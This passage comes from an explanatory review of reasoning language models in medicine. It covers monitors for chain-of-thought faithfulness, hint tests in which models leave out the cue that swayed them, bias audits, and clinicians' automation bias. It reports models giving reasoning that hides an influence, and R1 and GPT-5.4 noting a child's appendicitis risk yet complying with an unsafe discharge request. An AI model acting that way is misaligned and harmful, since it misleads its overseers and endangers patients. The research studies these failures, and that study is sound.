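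False alarms would also be common in practice. Suppose something misleading sways 20 of every 1,000 answers. A monitor that catches 78% of them would flag about 16, along with 49 of the other 980, so roughly one alarm in four would be real. At the 19% catch rate for GPT-5.4's responses, about one in 14 would be real.

### What withheld traces mean for hospitals

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google withhold the full reasoning traces of their leading models. A hospital that uses one of these models through the provider's online service therefore can't run the kind of monitor that worked best. Linzmayer and Elhadad conclude that whether to expose a model's traces is a safety decision for every clinical system built on that model.

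One alternative is to use an open model and keep its traces, but the open model GPT-OSS-120B was swayed more often than GPT-5.4. Across the two kinds of false cue, it was swayed on about 61% of the 1,153 questions, compared with 42% for GPT-5.4. If the guided monitor had checked every answer, about 13% of GPT-OSS-120B's answers would have been swayed without the monitor catching it, compared with 34% of GPT-5.4's. Without guidance, the figures would have been 33% and 38%, so the open model's advantage depends heavily on guidance that nobody has yet tested on new data.

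Every question in this comparison contains a misleading sentence, but most real cases may not. On questions without one, GPT-5.4 was right 78.1% of the time and GPT-OSS-120B 66.4%. A hospital that chose GPT-OSS-120B would give up nearly 12 points of accuracy on ordinary cases to catch more errors in the misleading ones. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how often the hospital's records mislead the model, which it could estimate by auditing a sample.

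Providers could ease the dilemma by running a monitor on their own models' traces, which they can read, and sending hospitals only any alarms. They could also give hospitals access to the traces under contract.

### Does silence mean that the reasoning is unfaithful?

All these studies treat mentioning the cue as a good sign and omitting it as a bad one. In *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, Kerem Zaman and Shashank Srivastava tested their view that a chain that omits the cue may just be incomplete. They ran hint tests on non-medical questions, mostly with small models, and reproduced the usual result. When a hint swayed the small models' answers, at least 80% of the chains did not mention it. They then examined the chains that omitted the hint in three other ways.

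First, they replaced each silent chain with three dots. This changed more than 20% of the answers in many settings and 60% in one, so some silent chains had contributed to the answers.

Second, they sampled many chains for each question and calculated the chance that at least one of a given number would mention the hint. For Gemma 3 4B and the professor hint, the chance was close to 90% with 16 chains. They see this as a sign that the model often takes account of the hint without writing it down. But the chance rises with the number of chains even if disclosure is rare. If each chain independently had a 13% chance of mentioning the hint, at least one of 16 chains would mention it 89% of the time. A doctor normally reads one chain, and in this example would see the hint mentioned only 13% of the time.

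The third test is the most convincing. It separates two routes by which a hint can raise the probability of the hinted answer:

direct effect = P(hinted question, original chain) − P(original question, original chain)

indirect effect = P(original question, hinted chain) − P(original question, original chain)

P is the probability of the hinted answer, and the hinted chain is one that the model wrote after seeing the hint but that doesn't mention it. Suppose the model gives amlodipine a 5% probability with the original question and chain. Adding the daughter's remark to the question but keeping the original chain raises the probability to 25%, a direct effect of 20 points. Using the hinted chain with the original question raises it from 5% to 35%, an indirect effect of 30 points. The hinted chain therefore influenced the answer even though it never mentioned the daughter.

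With the professor hint, Zaman and Srivastava found an indirect effect in all three small models on all three sets of questions. The experiment with the distilled R1's silent traces works on the same principle and had the same result in medicine. So a model does not necessarily make up a silent chain after choosing its answer. The language model that Zaman and Srivastava used to detect mentions of the hint was unreliable, since only 36% of the mentions it reported were real and it found only 31% of those that existed. But their conclusion held when they repeated the first test on chains that contained no words from the hint.

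*Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* acknowledges that hint tests can overstate unfaithfulness but argues that any notable amount of it is still dangerous. Whether a chain is called unfaithful or merely incomplete matters little to a doctor who wants to know whether the referral letter swayed the model. If the chain supports amlodipine without mentioning the daughter, the doctor can't find that out from it.

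She could instead rerun the model without the colleague's guess, which requires no trace. But she can do that only for an influence she already suspects, whereas a trace can reveal one nobody thought to look for.

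## Does explicit reasoning reduce bias?

A hospital can check whether a model treats poor patients differently by changing the patient's income in a case and running it again. Such tests show that models' medical answers sometimes depend on who the patient is. Having models reason before answering reduced this demographic bias in some tests, but not reliably. The evidence is also mixed for cognitive biases, errors of judgement that doctors make too, such as clinging to a first impression.

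### Changing only the patient's background

In a demographic swap, researchers give a model the same case several times and change only one attribute of the patient, such as age, sex, ethnicity or income. Omar, Soffer and colleagues published one of the largest tests of this kind in Nature Medicine in April 2025. They gave nine language models 1,000 emergency cases, each with 32 different patient backgrounds, and collected more than 1.7 million recommendations, according to Mount Sinai's *Is AI in Medicine Playing Fair?*. The models recommended CT or MRI scans more often for high-income patients and more often advised no further testing for low-income ones.

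The largest disparity was in mental health. According to *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare*, the models recommended a mental health assessment about six to seven times as often for LGBTQIA+ subgroups as for other groups. Neither clinical reasoning nor guidelines justified the differences, which appeared in all nine models.

Demographic details still affect newer models' recommendations. *Demographic prompt cues shift clinical recommendations in multimodal large language models* found in a test on dental X-rays that adding them changed the treatment plan in 9.0% of comparisons for GPT-5.4, 4.0% for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 2.0% for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

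### When a different answer is good medicine

A changed answer isn't always a sign of bias. It is justified if the altered attribute changes the likelihood of a disease, or the effects of a treatment, by enough to support the new answer. If a 25-year-old with lower abdominal pain is described as a woman instead of a man, the model should consider a pregnancy outside the womb. If the man with the swollen tongue is described as Black, lisinopril becomes a slightly more likely cause, because it is an ACE inhibitor, and these drugs cause such swelling more often in Black patients. But his income has no bearing on which drug caused the swelling.

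Automatic scoring can mark a chain of thought as biased for mentioning ethnicity, even when ethnicity is clinically relevant. In *Benchmarking large language models for HIV medical decision support*, Gemini 2.5 Pro lost marks for citing a patient's African descent as a reason to suspect a particular kidney disease, although the reasoning was clinically appropriate.

Swap tests, like tests of other edits, need a rerun of the unchanged prompt as a control. Young and Matthews (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?*, cite a study in which a clinical AI agent changed its action in 8.7% of identical reruns, and in 17.9% for decisions about caution with controlled drugs. If a swap and a plain rerun each change 9% of answers, the swap is not evidence of bias unless the changes mostly go in one direction.

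### The same models with and without a chain

*From Promising Capabilities to Pervasive Bias* (Lee, Shang and colleagues, 2026) contains the most relevant comparison in medicine. The researchers made 12 versions of about 190 emergency patients' records, combining two sexes with six racial categories. Models rated each patient's urgency from 1 (needs immediate life-saving treatment) to 5 (not urgent). The triage guidelines don't set different rules by race or sex, so the researchers treated systematic differences in ratings between versions as bias.

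The table shows the gap between the groups with the highest and lowest average ratings. It also shows how many of three statistical tests (for sex, race and their combination) found a significant difference.

| Model | Gap, direct answer | Gap, with chain | Significant tests, direct answer | Significant tests, with chain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.66 | 0.23 | 3 | 2 |
| GPT-4o | 0.30 | 0.21 | 1 | 2 |
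| Claude 3 Haiku | 0.63 | 0.23 | 3 | 1 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 0.57 | 0.14 | 3 | 0 |

The gap shrank for all four models with chain-of-thought reasoning, though GPT-4o had one more significant test result with it than without it. When GPT-4o-mini answered directly, it unexpectedly gave White men the least urgent average rating (3.05) and Native Hawaiian women the most urgent (2.38), the reverse of the usual disparities in health care.

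Lee and colleagues suggest that explicit reasoning helps models overlook irrelevant attributes. But their chain-of-thought prompt also added comprehensive guidelines, which could have narrowed the gaps without any reasoning. Judging from the decimals in the published averages, the direct answers seem to cover only 42 to 65 patients per model and the chain-of-thought answers 118 to 171, so the two conditions may not include the same patients. The fairer ratings may also have been less accurate, since the chain-of-thought prompt lowered triage accuracy from 56.8% to 51.0% in a separate test on 1,000 hospital records.

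A model can also treat groups similarly without chain-of-thought reasoning. Gemini 2.0 Flash, a non-reasoning model, showed no significant differences between groups, and neither did the reasoning model o3-mini.

Young and Matthews ran a cleaner comparison in November 2026, which included the same models with reasoning switched on and off. They tested 24 configurations of 17 models on pain cases, varying the patient's race and sex. Some prompts stated race and sex directly, while others only suggested them through the patient's name, in case an explicit label made the models more careful. None of the 1,386 comparisons showed a significant difference after correction for the number of tests.

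The result is reassuring for pain ratings, where the study could rule out differences of more than one point on a ten-point scale. Its estimates for opioid prescriptions were less precise. The study also can't show that reasoning reduces bias, because it detected no bias to reduce. The choice of model and settings mattered far more. The same White male reference patient received the high opioid dose in 6% of responses from one configuration and 93% from another.

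### Age and sex swaps on exam questions

Xu and colleagues varied patients' age and sex, but not race, in their audit of whether chains of thought drive models' answers. They calculated each model's accuracy on the original questions, on two versions with different ages and on one with the sex changed. They measured disparity as the highest of these four accuracies minus the lowest. On MedQA, the disparity was small for all the open models, at 1 to 7 percentage points, with a margin of error of up to 5 points.

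Averaged over four benchmarks, the gap between the highest and lowest accuracy was 0.26 for the distilled R1 and 0.09 for HuatuoGPT-o1. These averages are too unreliable to show that general reasoning training increases bias or that medical reasoning training reduces it. The swaps could be applied to 87% of the MedQA questions but only 3% to 30% of those in the other benchmarks. With 200 questions per benchmark, 3% is six questions, so one changed answer moves the accuracy by 17 percentage points. Chance variation also tends to widen the gap, because the gap is the highest accuracy minus the lowest. Xu and colleagues therefore interpret only the MedQA results. On the four-benchmark average, ordinary models ranged from 0.11 (Llama 3.1 8B) to 0.30 (Qwen2.5 14B), so the two reasoning models don't form a distinct group.

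Even the MedQA gaps may partly reflect sound medicine, because the tests changed a 40-year-old's age to 5, 12, 75 or 85, and many symptoms have different likely causes at those ages. But some changed answers were dangerous. In one, a demographic swap led a model to treat as non-urgent a case that resembled sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection.

### Reasoning and social bias outside medicine

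*How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* (2026) compared the instant and thinking modes of five models. Thinking mode made moral judgements less dependent on demographic details in three models and more dependent in none. Average reasoning length ranged from 33 tokens for Claude to 2,639 for Qwen3.5, so the study doesn't show how much reasoning is needed to reduce this dependence.

Other results are less favourable. *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) found that reasoning reduced implicit bias in only some model families. *Investigating Thinking Behaviours of Reasoning-Based Language Models for Social Bias Mitigation* (2025) found that bias can build up as a model reasons, although turning reasoning off worsened performance.

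### Does the chain mention the patient's background?

If a patient's race changed the answer, a doctor would want that to appear in the chain of thought. The medical swap studies give little evidence on how often it does. Lee and colleagues analysed the urgency ratings, not the chains. Xu and colleagues found that chains seldom mention edits, but that result combines changes to age and sex with changes to symptoms and severity.

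Stereotypes can appear openly in reasoning traces when the task requires the model to choose a patient's race or sex. In *Evaluating the Potential of Reasoning Large Language Models*, Docking, Li and colleagues (2026) had o3-mini and the full R1 write 36,000 fictional patient cases covering 18 conditions, then compared the patients' race and sex with US statistics. Black patients were overrepresented by a median of 44 percentage points for o3-mini and 31 for R1, compared with 15 in earlier published results for GPT-4.

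In a sample of 20 traces, R1 justified its choices with phrases such as "more prevalent in", without citing any figures. A reader could have spotted the stereotype, but R1 did not correct it after writing it out. Docking and colleagues suggest that reasoning about these associations may even have amplified them. They did not rerun GPT-4 with their own prompts, so their comparison of the two models is only approximate.

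A model can also give a biased answer without showing bias in its reasoning, or the reverse. *Do Biased Models Have Biased Thoughts?* (Rajwal, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured both kinds of bias in five general models and found correlations mostly below 0.6. In medicine, *MEDEQUALQA* (Ghosh, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) changed only the patients' pronouns and found cases in which GPT-4.1's reasoning shifted. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) treats stable answers and stereotype-free explanations as separate properties that each need testing. A hospital checking a model for racial bias therefore has to change the patient's race and compare the answers, because searching the reasoning for mentions of race can't establish that the model is fair.

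### Anchoring on a first impression

Anchoring, or relying too heavily on early information even when later findings contradict it, was one of the human biases that inspired early tests of medical models. *Addressing cognitive bias in medical language models* (Schmidgall and colleagues, 2024) introduced BiasMedQA, which adds misleading prompts based on seven cognitive biases to exam questions. The prompts reduced accuracy by 10% to 26%, depending on the model, and warning the models or showing them examples recovered only part of the loss. That study predates the first reasoning models, but the hint tests on GPT-5.4 and ChatGPT-5 show that newer models also follow misleading suggestions.

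*Development of a Framework for Evaluating Large Language Model Safety and Reliability* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on 54 difficult emergency cases from a Beijing hospital. In 24 of the cases, the initial findings pointed towards the wrong diagnosis. Each model answered every case three times, and two emergency physicians scored the diagnosis, next steps and treatment in each answer without knowing which model had written it. A low score on any of these counted as a failure.

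| Model | Failures with misleading first findings | Failures with rare diseases | Failures with treatment complications |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 6.9% | 9.1% | 6.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 6.9% | 16.7% | 15.2% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 9.7% | 6.1% | 6.1% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 22.2% | 37.9% | 33.3% |
| Grok 4 | 23.6% | 33.3% | 18.2% |
| GPT-5.1 | 26.4% | 28.8% | 18.2% |

On the misleading cases, R1 failed much less often than V3.1, which comes from the same base model but had less reasoning-oriented training, yet the reasoning models Grok 4 and GPT-5.1 failed most often. R1's advantage over V3.1 was at least as large on the other two kinds of case, which suggests that R1 was better at diagnosis in general, not specifically resistant to anchoring. The researchers call the result an association because the two models' training differed in several ways.

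Models can use reasoning to justify a wrong first impression, as one case shows. A 76-year-old man had weakness on one side and slurred speech, which suggested a stroke. But his blood pressure differed between his arms, which is a warning sign of a tear in the aorta. Standard stroke drugs can kill a patient with such a tear. Grok 4 and V3.1 kept to the stroke diagnosis and explained the difference away as a narrowed artery to the arm. R1 recognised the possible tear in two attempts but dropped it in the third and recommended drugs that could have killed him.

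Written reasoning can at least make anchoring easier to find. In *Information-seeking failures of large language models in agentic clinical reasoning* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.6 correctly inferred from a patient's drugs that the patient had a weak immune system, but assumed HIV was the cause. It then focused on Kaposi sarcoma, a cancer associated with HIV, and missed a relapsed lymphoma. A doctor who reads the reasoning can question the HIV assumption, which the diagnosis alone would not reveal.

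### Answering too soon

Premature closure means settling on a conclusion before having enough information to support it. *Quantifying and Mitigating Premature Closure in Frontier LLMs* (Handler, Bedi and Shah, 2026) tested for it by removing the correct option from 250 MedQA questions and allowing models to decline to answer. R1 still chose a wrong option 78% of the time, compared with 81% for Claude Opus 4.7, 64% for GPT-5.4 and 55% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

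R1 did worst of the five models on 861 more realistic health questions, giving inappropriately definite answers to 45% of them, compared with 21% for GPT-5.4. Its performance on misleading first findings therefore did not carry over to questions that called for a less definite answer. Its training may be part of the reason, because rewarding a model for matching the answer key does little to train it to say that no answer fits.

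Models sometimes identified a danger but still complied with an unsafe request. In one test, a five-year-old had clear signs of appendicitis, and the user asked for notes sending the child home with antibiotics. R1 and GPT-5.4 noted the risk but went along with the plan, while Gemini 2.5 Pro refused.

A simple instruction to hold back when uncertain cut R1's rate on the altered MedQA questions from 78% to 53%. It barely reduced accuracy on questions that had a right answer, except for Grok 3. But Handler and colleagues did not compare the same model with and without reasoning, so their results can't show whether reasoning makes premature closure better or worse.

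The evidence on anchoring has a similar gap. *Comparative Error Analysis of GPT-5.2 Reasoning Modes* compares modes of one model and classifies errors using categories such as anchoring, but labelling an error afterwards doesn't prove that a misleading detail caused it. None of these studies added a misleading finding to a case and then tested one model on that case with reasoning on and off. Researchers could do this by running each of the 24 Beijing cases with and without its misleading finding in both modes. If reasoning protects against anchoring, the misleading finding should cause fewer additional errors when reasoning is on.

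## Do clinicians and patients catch more errors when they see the reasoning?

Written reasoning can be useful if it helps readers catch mistakes, even if it doesn't describe how the model reached its answer. But in two large experiments, one with lay people and one with medical students, explanations made participants more likely to accept an AI's advice whether it was right or wrong. Practising doctors have been harder to mislead in some tests, but there is little evidence that they found the errors by reading the reasoning.

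Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's advice without enough scrutiny. Researchers first described it in aviation, according to the 2026 review *Augmentation or erosion?*. To show whether written reasoning increases or reduces this bias, researchers have to report results separately for cases where the AI was wrong. If the AI is usually right, an explanation can raise average accuracy while making people miss more of its errors.

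### 101 radiologists and 20 patients

The most favourable result for chain of thought comes from Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*. They recruited 101 US radiologists with an average of nearly 14 years of medical experience. Each radiologist saw a short description and one or two CT or MRI images for the same 20 patients from the New England Journal of Medicine's Image Challenge, and typed a diagnosis for each patient instead of choosing from a list.

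The team randomly assigned participants to four groups. One group of 24 had no AI. Another 24 saw a diagnosis from GPT-4 with little or no explanation, and 30 saw a list of GPT-4's five most likely diagnoses, each with a short justification. The last 23 saw a chain of thought of about 190 words that ended in a single diagnosis. The team did not correct GPT-4's errors.

| Advice from GPT-4 | Cases GPT-4 got right | Gain over no AI, in points (95% interval) | Followed when right | Followed when wrong |
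|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain diagnosis | 15 of 20 | 5.0 (−1.8 to 11.8) | 81% to 90% | 25% to 31% |
| List of five | 13 of 20 (first choice) | 2.5 (−4.0 to 9.0) | 75% to 88% | 63% to 80% |
| Chain of thought | 16 of 20 | 12.2 (5.3 to 19.2) | 91% to 94% | 30% |

The ranges in the last two columns show separate rates for cases with correct and incorrect explanations. The chain-of-thought group also beat the plain-diagnosis group by 7.2 points (0.3 to 14.2). Spitzer and colleagues conclude that the reasoning helped radiologists find and correct GPT-4's errors.

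### Did the reasoning expose the errors?

Reading the chain of thought didn't clearly help radiologists catch errors. Those who read it followed wrong diagnoses 30.4% of the time, compared with 25.0% to 30.6% for those who saw a plain diagnosis. GPT-4's chains ended in a wrong diagnosis in only four cases, so the 30.4% comes from just 92 decisions, and the study could have missed a modest difference in either direction.

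Two differences account for the 7.2-point advantage over plain advice. GPT-4 was right on one more case when it wrote out its steps, which is worth about 4.4 points. The published rates also imply that radiologists accepted about 92% of its right diagnoses when they came with reasoning and about 89% when they came without it, which is worth about 2.8 points. So if reading the reasoning helped, it seems to have done so by persuading radiologists to accept right answers.

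The team also compared the groups on only the cases where GPT-4's diagnosis and explanation were right in every format or wrong in every format. Accuracy was 94.0% with chain of thought, 95.8% with the list, 89.6% with the plain diagnosis and 77.6% without AI, and chain of thought no longer had a significant effect. These percentages are consistent with a set of only eight cases, and the high accuracy suggests that GPT-4 was right on nearly all of them. The comparison is therefore too small to rule out a benefit, and it gave the radiologists few errors to catch.

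One analysis does support the team's conclusion. After they adjusted for whether GPT-4's diagnosis and explanation were correct, the odds of a right answer were still about 1.7 times as high with the chain of thought as with plain advice. But with so few cases, the adjustment can't fully separate the effect of the format from the difficulty of the cases GPT-4 got wrong in each format.

The chain of thought fares better against the list of five diagnoses. When the list's first diagnosis was wrong, radiologists followed it 63% to 80% of the time. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that doctors take a list of five to be complete and stop looking for other diagnoses. Showing doctors alternatives may therefore not reduce overreliance, although these lists gave only a brief reason for each diagnosis.

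The radiologists also probably did not check the chains step by step. They accepted right diagnoses at similar rates whether the explanation was correct (90.8%) or not (94.0%). Judging by the percentages, half of the 16 right diagnoses came with a faulty explanation. A radiologist who recognises the disease in the scan has little reason to care about a faulty step, and ignoring it kept accuracy high here. But the histamine error in the angioedema example would go uncorrected in the same way.

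### Lay people judging moles

*Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025; published in *Nature Medicine* in August 2026) tested explanations on both lay people and doctors. In one experiment, 623 people without medical training each looked at 12 photographs of moles and decided whether each mole was harmless or a melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer. An image classifier gave a prediction for each photograph, and two of the 12 predictions were wrong.

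Every participant saw the classifier's prediction and its confidence. Some also saw a heat map, similar images with the same label, or a written explanation by GPT-4V, a version of GPT-4 that can read images. The table shows how much the advice changed participants' accuracy, in percentage points.

| Shown with the prediction | AI right | AI wrong | All images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing more | +8.6 | −14.6 | +4.8 |
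| Heat map | +9.5 | −15.3 | +5.5 |
| Similar images | +10.9 | −17.0 | +6.3 |
| Written explanation | +13.4 | −21.1 | +7.7 |

The written explanation helped most when the AI was right and did the most harm when it was wrong. It gave better results overall because the AI was usually right. On these figures, adding the explanation to the AI's prediction raises average accuracy if the AI is right more than about 58% of the time. That average counts a missed melanoma and a false alarm as equally bad, although a missed melanoma is worse for the patient.

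The classifier made the predictions and GPT-4V wrote reasons for them, so the explanations were by design justifications after the fact. In one case, the classifier mistook an unusual but harmless mole for a melanoma. GPT-4V then described the mole using the standard warning signs, writing that one half did not match the other. The researchers say the explanations rarely invented a sign. More often, they cited signs that were only partly present or hard to see, which a lay person can't easily dispute.

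Participants were also poor judges of the explanations' quality. Three dermatologists had rated each explanation. When the AI was right, the advantage of text over heat maps and similar images was more noticeable among explanations rated low-quality. In an MIT article about the study, *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, Zewe reports that lay people found vague or generic explanations more convincing.

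### Why the physicians seemed immune

In the other experiment, 153 primary care physicians named up to three possible diagnoses for each of 12 skin images. Wrong AI predictions barely changed their accuracy, whichever type of explanation they saw. Orson Xu, the lead author, says in Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* that experts can check an explanation against what they already know, while less experienced users may be convinced partly by the explanation itself.

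This account is plausible, but the physicians' accuracy had little room to fall, because their first diagnosis without AI was right only 11.5% of the time. Copying a wrong prediction doesn't lower a doctor's score on an image she would have got wrong anyway, so a stable score doesn't show that she noticed the error. The lay people started at 69.7% on a question with two possible answers, so every switch to a wrong prediction replaced a right answer with a wrong one.

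To separate the effect of expertise from that of task difficulty, the researchers gave the physicians' task to 320 medical students, who deferred to the AI more often than the physicians did. The researchers counted participants as deferential if they were right only on images where the AI was right. That would include participants who didn't know the diagnosis on the two or three images the AI got wrong, so part of the difference may reflect knowledge of skin disease instead of willingness to question the AI.

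The written explanations did not make the physicians more accurate than a prediction alone did. Their first diagnoses improved by 25.8 points with the prediction alone and by 17.7 with the explanation, a difference that could be due to chance. The one clear benefit of the explanations was that the physicians' confidence tracked their accuracy better (a correlation of 0.49, compared with 0.08 without AI). A doctor who can better tell when she is likely to be wrong can ask a colleague, even if the explanation didn't correct her answer.

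### How explanations inflate trust

In *When Medical AI Explanations Help and When They Harm*, Khanna, Wang and colleagues (2025) measured how much weight people give to advice with and without an explanation. The participants, whom the paper often calls physicians, were 257 medical students in their fourth to sixth years in Wuhan, China. For each of 15 prescribing questions, the students divided 100 percentage points among five possible drugs. They then saw a recommendation from GPT-4o, which was right about 73% of the time, and revised their numbers. About half of the students also saw GPT-4o's explanation.

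The table shows the average probability that students finally gave to the correct drug.

| Situation | Without explanation | With explanation |
|---|---|---|
| AI right | 87.4% | 93.7% |
| AI wrong | 14.3% | 9.4% |
| AI right, student wrong at first | 74.6% | 88.4% |
| AI wrong, student right at first | 35.7% | 21.3% |

Explanations raised average accuracy by 3.3 points, but they did the most harm to students who had the right answer before the AI gave them a wrong one. Hospitals rely on humans to overrule the AI in that situation.

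The researchers also calculated the AI accuracy implied by each student's revised estimates. Suppose a student gives a drug a 30% chance and the AI then recommends it. If she knows that the AI is right 73% of the time and that its errors are spread evenly over the other four drugs, she should raise her estimate to about 82%. If she raises it to 90%, she is treating the AI as about 84% accurate.

By this measure, students who saw explanations treated the AI as 88.2% accurate when it was right and 79.2% accurate when it was wrong. The paper's headline figure is that they overrated it by 15.2 points (88.2 minus 73). But students who saw no explanation treated it as 83.9% accurate when it was right, so the explanations added only 4.3 points. Some of the other 10.9 points may be reasonable, because a student can often tell that a question is easy and that the AI is likely to get it right. The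 increase for wrong advice, from 75.8% without explanations to 79.2% with them, is more worrying.

Telling students how sure the AI was did not clearly protect them from its errors. Some students saw recommendations such as "70% atorvastatin, 30% fenofibrate" instead of a single drug. When the AI was wrong, explanations lowered these students' scores by 6.6 points, compared with 3.1 for those who saw a single drug. Khanna and colleagues argue that a convincing explanation makes people overconfident even when the AI states its uncertainty. But the difference is small enough to be chance, so their data don't establish that percentages made the problem worse.

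### Deliberately wrong advice

Doctors with training in AI can also be misled. Ihsan Qazi of the Lahore University of Management Sciences and his colleagues tested this in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, a randomised trial from summer 2025. The 44 physicians, all registered in Pakistan, had completed a 20-hour course that included how to evaluate AI output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations. For half of the physicians, the researchers deliberately put errors in three of the six recommendations.

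Three reviewers, unaware of which group each physician was in, scored the diagnoses, the evidence for and against them, and the proposed next steps. The group given error-free advice averaged 84.9%, and the group given advice with planted errors averaged 73.3%. The adjusted difference was 14.0 points (95% interval 8.3 to 19.7). If the groups did equally well on the three unaltered cases, the difference on the altered ones was about 28 points. NEJM Clinician reports that only about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, so the effect on those who read the wrong advice was probably larger.

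All the physicians in the trial had access to AI advice, so the trial can't show whether wrong advice left them worse off than no advice. The researchers also didn't compare recommendations with and without reasoning, so the trial doesn't establish whether the explanations contributed to automation bias. It is good evidence that a short course doesn't remove that bias.

### A warning light from other models

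In a follow-up trial, Qazi, Ali and colleagues tried to reduce the bias without giving doctors more text to read. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (2026), 72 AI-trained physicians evaluated six cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. Three of the recommendations contained planted errors. The treatment group received a general reminder of ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark. For each case, they also saw a traffic light and a numerical accuracy rating averaged from three language models of different families, which served as a specific warning.

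Physicians who received both cues scored 7.6 points higher than those who saw only the recommendations (95% interval 1.4 to 13.9). The trial doesn't show which cue caused the difference, but it was more likely the traffic light, because a doctor can't use a general accuracy figure to decide which of six recommendations to doubt.

The result supports comparing one model's answer with another's, as Moëll and colleagues' data suggested, but it may overstate the benefit in practice. People planted these errors, and other models might recognise them easily. When ChatGPT makes its own mistake on a hard case, models trained on similar text may make the same mistake and show a green light.

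### What patients and physicians notice

Patients have less medical knowledge to check an answer against, and they may favor answers with the wrong features. For the human-rated part of their study, Afolabi and colleagues had ChatGPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each briefly answer 30 questions from Reddit's medical forum r/AskDocs. Five physicians and ten lay people rated the answers from 1 to 5 without knowing which model had written them.

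| Average rating | ChatGPT-5 | Claude Opus 4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical accuracy (physicians) | 4.03 | 3.65 | 3.49 |
| Logical consistency (physicians) | 4.10 | 4.06 | 4.02 |
| Ease of understanding (lay people) | 3.83 | 4.03 | 4.20 |
| Clear steps to take (lay people) | 4.36 | 3.87 | 3.65 |

The lay people found answers easiest to understand when they came from the model that physicians considered least accurate. They trusted ChatGPT (3.98) only slightly more than Claude (3.91). They were still sensitive to quality, since, like the physicians, they preferred ChatGPT when rating whether an answer gave clear steps to take.

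The physicians rated the three models almost equally logical but found clear differences in accuracy, so coherence was a poor guide to which answers were medically right. They saw only short answers and could not know how the models had produced them, although Afolabi and colleagues describe the ratings as measures of faithfulness. There were few raters and they agreed only moderately, so small differences in the table mean little.

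### Experience helps, up to a point

Physicians are not always as resilient as they were in the skin-lesion study. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI system. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of mammograms that inexperienced readers rated correctly fell from 79.7% to 19.8%. For very experienced readers, it fell from 82.3% to 45.5%. The high starting accuracy left room for a decline, which makes this test more informative than one in which doctors began at 11.5%. But the first ten suggestions were always right, which encouraged trust, and the readers saw a suggested category instead of written reasoning.

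Explanations don't affect all specialists the same way. *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* compared how accurate 76 dermatologists were when they saw plain AI predictions and when they saw explained ones. Average accuracy rose from 79.9% to 82.7% with explanations, but only 34 dermatologists improved and 20 got worse.

How easily a person can check the advice probably matters as much as expertise. The review *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that people defer more to an AI when its output is harder to verify. The doctor prescribing apixaban can look up the patient's weight, but a lay person can't look up whether a border counts as "irregular". None of these experiments separately tested the effect of facts that can be looked up.

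Doctors could also form their own opinion before they see the AI's. In the skin-lesion study, more people were deferential when they saw the advice first, and the increase among physicians was largest with written explanations, at 19 points. Zewe reports that making users commit to a diagnosis before they see the AI's suggestion might work better. But Spitzer and colleagues cite a trial in which suggestions improved diagnoses if doctors saw them early and hardly helped once they had formed a hypothesis. The two findings are compatible, because being more open to advice helps doctors more when the advice is good and harms them more when it is bad. In the skin-lesion study, the order made no difference to final accuracy.

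Physicians may defer to AI less in ordinary practice than in experiments. In *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a randomised trial with real patients, a classifier could not reliably distinguish the notes of physicians who had a chatbot's help from those of physicians who didn't. This suggests that physicians didn't simply copy the chatbot's output, but it doesn't show what they did when the chatbot was wrong.

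### What real reasoning traces might change

These studies did not test the reasoning traces of models such as R1, so their results apply most directly to the explanations in a model's response. Spitzer and colleagues instructed GPT-4, which is not a reasoning model, to give step-by-step explanations, and the lay people in the skin-lesion study read one model's reasons for another model's prediction.

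A trace often contains doubts, alternatives and abandoned ideas that the response leaves out, and a doctor who sees it switch between heparin and surgery may stop to think. But R1's traces are several times as long as the chains in the radiology experiment, especially when they end in a wrong answer. A busy reader may skim one and trust the answer more because the trace sounds thorough.

Researchers could test this by giving clinicians the same answers from one reasoning model, including its natural errors, and varying only whether they see the answer alone, the response or the full trace. Using identical answers would avoid the problem in the radiology study, where the group that saw the chain also received better advice. The experiment would need many more than four wrong answers, and it should record time spent and right answers rejected as well as errors caught. Adding the traffic light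 as another condition would show whether clinicians catch more errors by reading a trace than by glancing at a second opinion.

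## How benchmark scores compare with results in clinical care

DeepSeek-R1 answered 93 of 100 licensing-exam questions correctly in Moëll and colleagues' test. When other researchers gave it admission notes from ten Chinese hospitals, its diagnosis was fully correct for only 64% of patients. Part of the gap comes from stricter marking in the hospital test, and neither score measures whether patients would do better if their doctors used the model.

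The studies below range from tests on exam questions to tests with real patients. Most scored the model's answers, not its reasoning, so a good result doesn't show that the written steps helped.

### Exam questions without the expected answer

Bedi, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, tested whether models could still answer exam questions when the expected option was missing. They replaced the right option in 100 MedQA questions with "None of the other answers". In the angioedema question, this change would remove "lisinopril", leaving amlodipine, metformin, atorvastatin and the new option. A model that can identify which drugs cause the swelling should reject the first three.

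A clinician checked the altered questions and confirmed that the new option was correct in 68 of them. Six models, prompted to reason step by step, then answered both the original and altered versions of those 68 questions.

| Model | Right, original form | Right, altered form | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
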